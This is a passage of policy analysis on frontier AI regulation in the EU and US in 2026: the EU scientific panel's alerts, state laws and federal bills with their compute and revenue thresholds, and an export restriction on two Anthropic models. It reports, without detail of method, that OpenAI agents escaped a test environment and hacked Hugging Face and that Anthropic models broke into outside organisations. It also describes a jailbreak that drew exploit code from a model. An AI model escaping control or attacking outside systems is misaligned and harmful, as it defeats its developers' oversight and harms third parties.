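The European Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, with at most three nationals of any country. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Most are academics, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence, misuse and the measurement of compute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles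 Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Members must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

The panel may issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The first ground covers any general-purpose model, including one the Commission has already classified. A small model with surprising abilities could prompt an alert on the second.

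An alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts, explain why the panel is issuing it, and add anything else the panel thinks relevant, including information it gathered itself. Generic opposition is therefore not enough for an alert. "Concrete" and "identifiable" also seem to exclude the purely hypothetical risk that the court rejected in *Pfizer*. But suspicion is a low standard of proof, and the panel doesn't have to show that harm is likely.

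The panel may find the evidence standard hard to meet because much of the relevant information about a model is confidential. Article 91 therefore allows the panel to ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The panel must justify the request, and the Commission can refuse it.

The alert differs most from a controversy trigger in its voting rule. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 of 60. Scientific controversies usually start with a credible minority, and in the tern example, three of the ten ecologists were enough to meet California's trigger. The same share of the panel, 18 members, would be too few to issue an alert.

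The majority rule is somewhat less strict than it seems, because members vote on whether there is reason to suspect a risk, not on whether the risk is real. A member who thinks a model is probably safe could still believe that a colleague's result deserves checking. The rule also stops a single mistaken expert from triggering an alert. But if members vote on whether they personally believe the risk is real, they will filter out the disputes that most need study.

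After an alert, the Commission may choose to use its investigative powers, once it has informed the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can request documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, particularly after an alert about a concrete risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts, who may include panel members, to run the tests. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

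The Commission can decline to act on even a well-reasoned alert, unlike a Californian agency faced with a fair argument. An alert doesn't delay a release either. Outsiders can't issue alerts, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw has to persuade panel members to take it up.

The panel does not seem to have issued any alert by early December 2026, though one could have gone unannounced, since alerts go to the AI Office over a secure channel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control and a regular one on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work between the two, which included contributing questions to the AI Office's inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions no alert. Contributing questions is quicker than assembling 31 votes for an alert, but it leaves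 no reasoned finding that outsiders could later hold the Commission to.

### The Commission's powers in use

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet.

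The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, put the number of companies that received the copyright questions at about twenty in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, and said about ten, some of them Chinese, received the safety questions. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

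Virkkunen later described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed the Code has some room to argue that it doesn't need them.

The most serious inquiry concerns events during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar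 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. An alert must include a description of the facts, so incomplete reporting hinders the panel as well as the AI Office.

In an open letter, three civil society groups ask the Commission to move faster and to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about compute and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter, which is summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

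Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, although its drafters presumably had planned trials in mind, not escapes.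 If the lawyers are right, the duty to assess a model begins too late for one that causes harm during the developer's own testing.

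## Statutes and bills that use compute, revenue and spending

American lawmakers have mostly set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and many apply it only to large developers. California's law requires developers to publish their own assessments by the time of release. Several bills in Congress would require outsiders to examine the developer or the model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

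### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

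Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it releases the model. A smaller company's report gives basic information, such as a contact address, the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

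SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition is partly a test of uplift, because it excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

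The company writes the assessment and decides whether the risk is acceptable, and no official has to read the report before the company releases the model. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have required outside audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped that requirement.

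New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Both laws require developers to publish safety information but let them decide whether to release a model.

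Illinois legislators passed a frontier model bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The consultancy ML Strategies groups Illinois with California and New York as states whose laws use compute to define the models they cover.

These thresholds will become outdated, and California has only a weak way of updating them. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the Legislature would have to pass another law.

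### Testing by the Department of Energy

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the company. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme, and developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market.

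The bill makes testing compulsory but does not require approval. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's commentary, notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers. The blogger still calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme", because companies would have to hand over information or pay the fine, and expects it to become active regulation. That seems likely, since the department would also have to send Congress a yearly recommendation for federal oversight. But the bill provides no new money, and with too few testers, compulsory testing could delay releases and reveal little about the models.

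The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction, and Legisletter records no action since.

### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), licensed private organizations would examine the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer's duties then depend on money. It contains no capability threshold, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the bill's obligations depend on what a system can do.

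| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model by the time of release; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit of compliance with it |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed organization |

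A company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on research but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model.

The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own framework. The assessment of a very large developer is harder because it must determine whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. An independent verification organization (IVO) does this work under a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO must be independent of the AI industry, and it can see unredacted records and question staff. The assessment also covers models that the company uses only internally.

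The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Disagreement among experts could easily change the result. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $2 billion and a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in harm. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes. At one in twenty, the expected harm is $5 billion and it fails. The bill leaves the IVO to choose between such estimates, subject to the Under Secretary's rules, and doesn't require it to report that qualified people disagree.

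An IVO must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the IVO has another seven to judge the plan. These deadlines don't depend on release dates, so a company could launch a new model the week after one report, and the next might come almost six months later. If the IVO decides that new capabilities have invalidated its earlier conclusion, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, but neither step delays a release.

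Only an emergency order can do that. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if its developer is small. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The government would have to justify each order, and a developer that received none could go ahead.

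The bill's most questionable provision lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The same clause says the thresholds should capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and it directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could make the obvious correction of lowering the compute threshold.

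The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal. The bill came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful on balance.

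The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and it would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which strengthens her position. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

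### Review by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act comes closest to approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would also receive information about training, safety tests and release plans. It would check the model for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

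The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

That last rule has the opposite effect to the delay over the bridge in Bray, which amounted to a refusal. It protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency and gives the agency a reason to concentrate on the most worrying models. The risk is that a model that is hard to evaluate, perhaps because experts disagree about it, is also the most likely to use up the 60 days. A legislature worried about this could let the government ask a court for more time in disputed cases.

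Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, because the NSA knows about attacks and vulnerabilities that an outside company may not. His bill would make the review compulsory, whereas an executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to offer access to new models. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him saying that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

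### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would bind, published an "Advanced AI Framework" in June 2026 and later shared a draft bill based on it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would bind developers of very large models that have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would cover the start-up with heavy spending and no sales that stays in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier.

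Under the draft bill, developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

A model could be blocked only if the risk were foreseeable and near-term, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue the order first and defend it afterwards.

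Anthropic has an interest in these details. Its proposal would impose costs that Anthropic and rivals such as OpenAI can afford more easily than a new competitor that has just crossed the threshold. The draft would also override some state laws and limit the government's power to stop a release. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the spending test would bring in more developers than a revenue test alone.

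WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other industry leaders agreed with a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower development. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators a continuing place inside OpenAI, as Anthropic had. President Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But audits and reports would be a small expense for either company. A long delay to a new model could cost far more, and the companies have the most at stake in the provisions on who can impose a delay.

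### Why laws count revenue and spending

Entity-based thresholds have a practical appeal because a company knows its revenue before it starts to train a model, and accountants can check that figure more easily than outsiders can check the company's compute. They also suit duties that don't concern a single release, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or monitoring how staff use an unreleased model. California's legislators gave another reason in SB 53's findings, which was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

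Research spending is a better measure than revenue for a law about danger. Revenue reflects how well a company sells its products, and a lot of it may come from older models or other businesses. Research spending is more closely tied to what the company is about to build, and it rises before release, while revenue mostly arrives afterwards. Under SB 53, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 doesn't become a large developer until 2027, and by then its model may have been in use for a year.

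The main objection is that a small developer can release a dangerous model. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law. The problem is worst for models that anyone can download for free, because they may earn their developers almost nothing, so a revenue test is likely to miss them.

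Defenders can answer that the largest companies usually reach a new capability first. If assessors find that a leading model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the government has some warning before smaller developers catch up. This is a reasonable argument for starting with the largest companies, but it leaves open what a regulator should do once a small developer catches up. The warning may also be short if that developer can train its model on the outputs of the larger company's model.

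SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply their financial tests only to companies that already have a frontier model, so each added test shrinks the group that faces the heavier duties and brings in no company that falls below the compute threshold. If a legislature wants revenue or spending to compensate for the weaknesses of compute, it has to make either test enough by itself. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would then face assessment even if none of its models had crossed 10^26.

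Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* describes the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, a federal disclosure bill. It would cover a company if its model used more than 10^26 operations, had more than 10 million monthly users or 10 million monthly downloads, or performed at levels that could pose serious risks. The last condition is a capability threshold. The download threshold would cover a popular free model, but only after release. The company would have to disclose its training data sources, safety tests and known risks, under rules that the Federal Trade Commission would write.

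### A model below the thresholds

Suppose a firm with $80 million in yearly revenue has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the rental price used earlier for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the computing would have cost about $70 million, which such a firm could raise from investors. Several credible experts have tested an early version and published evidence that it gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, but other experts dispute their method. The firm plans to release the model next month.

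| Law or proposal | Does it cover the model? | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | No, the compute is half the threshold | Nothing |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, for the same reason | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if its compute threshold is below 5 × 10^25 | Depends on coverage |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | No | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Nothing |
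| American AI Security Act (bill) | Depends on how officials define a covered model | NSA review, if covered |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (bill) | Possibly, because of its capabilities | Disclosure only, with timing left to the rules |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | No, the firm is too small | Nothing |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, if the firm offers the model in the EU | Risk assessment, by the Code of Practice's timetable if the firm has signed |

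The experts' warning does not change most of these results. The firm's $80 million in yearly revenue is well above the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer, but the firm has no frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer under the Act. Even if the Secretary of Commerce were convinced that the experts were right, the Act's emergency power would not let him issue an order to the firm.

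SB 53 lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Such an incident requires actual harm in most cases, and a test result showing that a model could cause harm does not qualify. The FRONTIER Act provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks. These panels advise on whether an IVO should get or keep its licence, but they cannot send a model for assessment.

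If the firm doubled its training compute to just over 10^26, it would have to publish a report by the time of release under SB 53, but its revenue would still exempt it from including an assessment of catastrophic risk. It would also become a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, which would allow the Secretary to issue an emergency order, but without $1 billion in spending over three years it would not need an audit or an IVO. Of the American bills that use a compute threshold, only Hawley and Blumenthal's would have the government test the model.

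EU law covers the model because the EU's threshold is lower and doesn't depend on revenue. The firm could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have trouble showing that the model is harmless while qualified experts publish evidence that it isn't. Their evidence therefore matters in the EU even if the scientific panel never issues an alert.

### Review before release and the First Amendment

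A federal law that made this firm wait for a review would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing systems that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would damage national security.

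The government would answer that it already examines drugs and aircraft before anyone may sell them, and that an AI model is a product too. Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning applies less well to a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. A developer could argue instead that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025, in a Florida lawsuit over a chatbot, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output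 was speech.

Even if a model is partly speech, the government has more freedom to regulate what it does than what it expresses. The Second Circuit made this distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* in 2001, when it upheld an order against publishing a program that decrypted DVDs. Under this distinction, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is fairly easy to defend. A test of whether it will explain how to grow a pathogen is harder to defend, because the danger lies in what the model tells people. In *United States v. Progressive* in 1979, a federal judge did block a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

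Procedure would matter a great deal if courts treated the review as a prior restraint. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, required the censor to act within a short, fixed period and bear the burden of proof, and required a prompt court decision. The American AI Security Act sets a fixed period and allows release by default, so the NSA cannot block a model by doing nothing. A developer that rejected the agency's recommendations would still need quick access to a court, where the government would have to prove its case.

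The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable on this point. The Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of proof at a hearing inside the department, but courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Courts would then have to uphold the final order unless it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Where experts disagreed, a judge would probably accept the Secretary's choice between them if he explained it. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best, since a judge would have to agree before anything stopped. It is also the slowest of the three in an emergency, and a judge without technical training would have to weigh the experts' evidence first, which went imperfectly at Standing Rock.

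Compulsory access also affects trade secrets, which the Fifth Amendment protects as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, could not claim compensation for the disclosure of safety data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. The company did have a possible claim over data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality. A statute that sends model weights to the NSA would therefore be less exposed to compensation claims if it stated in advance who may see the weights and what the agency may do with them.

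## Executive Order 14409: a classified capability threshold

On June 2, 2026, President Trump created a voluntary scheme with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA already had a role in this scheme when Gottheimer and Lawler proposed compulsory NSA review in November. The scheme uses a capability threshold for cyber skills, which officials measure with classified tests. Developers can decline to take part, so the threshold isn't strictly a trigger for mandatory assessment. But within four weeks of the order, the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of another.

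### What the order provides

The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for cyber capability and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Department of War was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Only cyber capability counts, so the ability to help someone build a biological weapon would not by itself make a model covered.

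The order then says that the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This most naturally means that the director sets the threshold, since the previous sentence tells the departments to determine one, but it could also mean that the director decides whether a particular model has reached it. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, but doesn't name the official who answers. The departments share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

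A developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the developer and the government choose together and that use early access to strengthen their defences. They receive the model before the public does, although news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

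The order gives the government no power to refuse a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. A third clause states that the order creates no enforceable rights. A developer that hands over its model therefore gets no assurance that another part of the government will not act against it.

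### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

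Lutnick gave no basis for the restriction beyond the laws he cited, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did such assessments, and that this kind of letter did not need the usual review by other departments.

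Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. How the finding reached the government is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with the White House, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

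Anthropic then gave Amazon's tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government offered nothing as specific in public.

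The best argument for the restriction is that a small failure may predict a larger one. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US and British governments, had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though it conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every model, and Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model because of one would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

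Both sides agreed that the underlying model was powerful, so a capability threshold would not have settled this dispute. They disagreed about the safeguards, which the order's benchmark doesn't cover. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
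- how many different attacks it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first. A published scale of this kind would at least have required the Commerce Department to say which score it was concerned about.

### Is using a model an export?

Six days after the letter, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and the legal basis. One of them was Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

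Lutnick had relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the department demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will end up using the item.

Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful that a person who asks a chatbot a question has received one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such a user never sees the model's weights or source code, and that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could use the answers for distillation. But its rules don't treat sharing ordinary compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as a controlled release, even though an engineer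 can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' offensive abilities gives the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military use. But it found no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide licence requirement, since the regulation is about particular countries such as China and Russia. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it.

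Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the restriction set aside. The government withdrew it a week later.

### How the restriction ended

The withdrawal came in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

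By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government had to act so abruptly, but the public knows of CAISI's judgment only through Anthropic.

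In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though the June 2 order had disclaimed such approval. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

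OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick sent his second letter. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, named after the most capable of the three versions, said OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. It also said that, at the government's request, OpenAI was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

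TechSpot, citing The Information, reports a stronger version, in which Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. That would be close to licensing, whereas sharing a list of customers is a courtesy. OpenAI's public statement supports only the sharing of a list, although a company hoping for a quick general release had reason to phrase things mildly.

General release of GPT-5.6 followed on July 9 (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The delay was therefore about two weeks, well within the 30 days the order contemplates. But the framework did not exist yet, and OpenAI's announcement did not identify any threshold that GPT-5.6 had crossed. OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable, according to Axios.

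### The August framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies at the White House the next day. Nearly everything reported about its contents comes from anonymous sources.

Three of them said the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment. The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

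Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest description of the framework. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those criteria. This definition seems broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capability. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves little time to fix problems.

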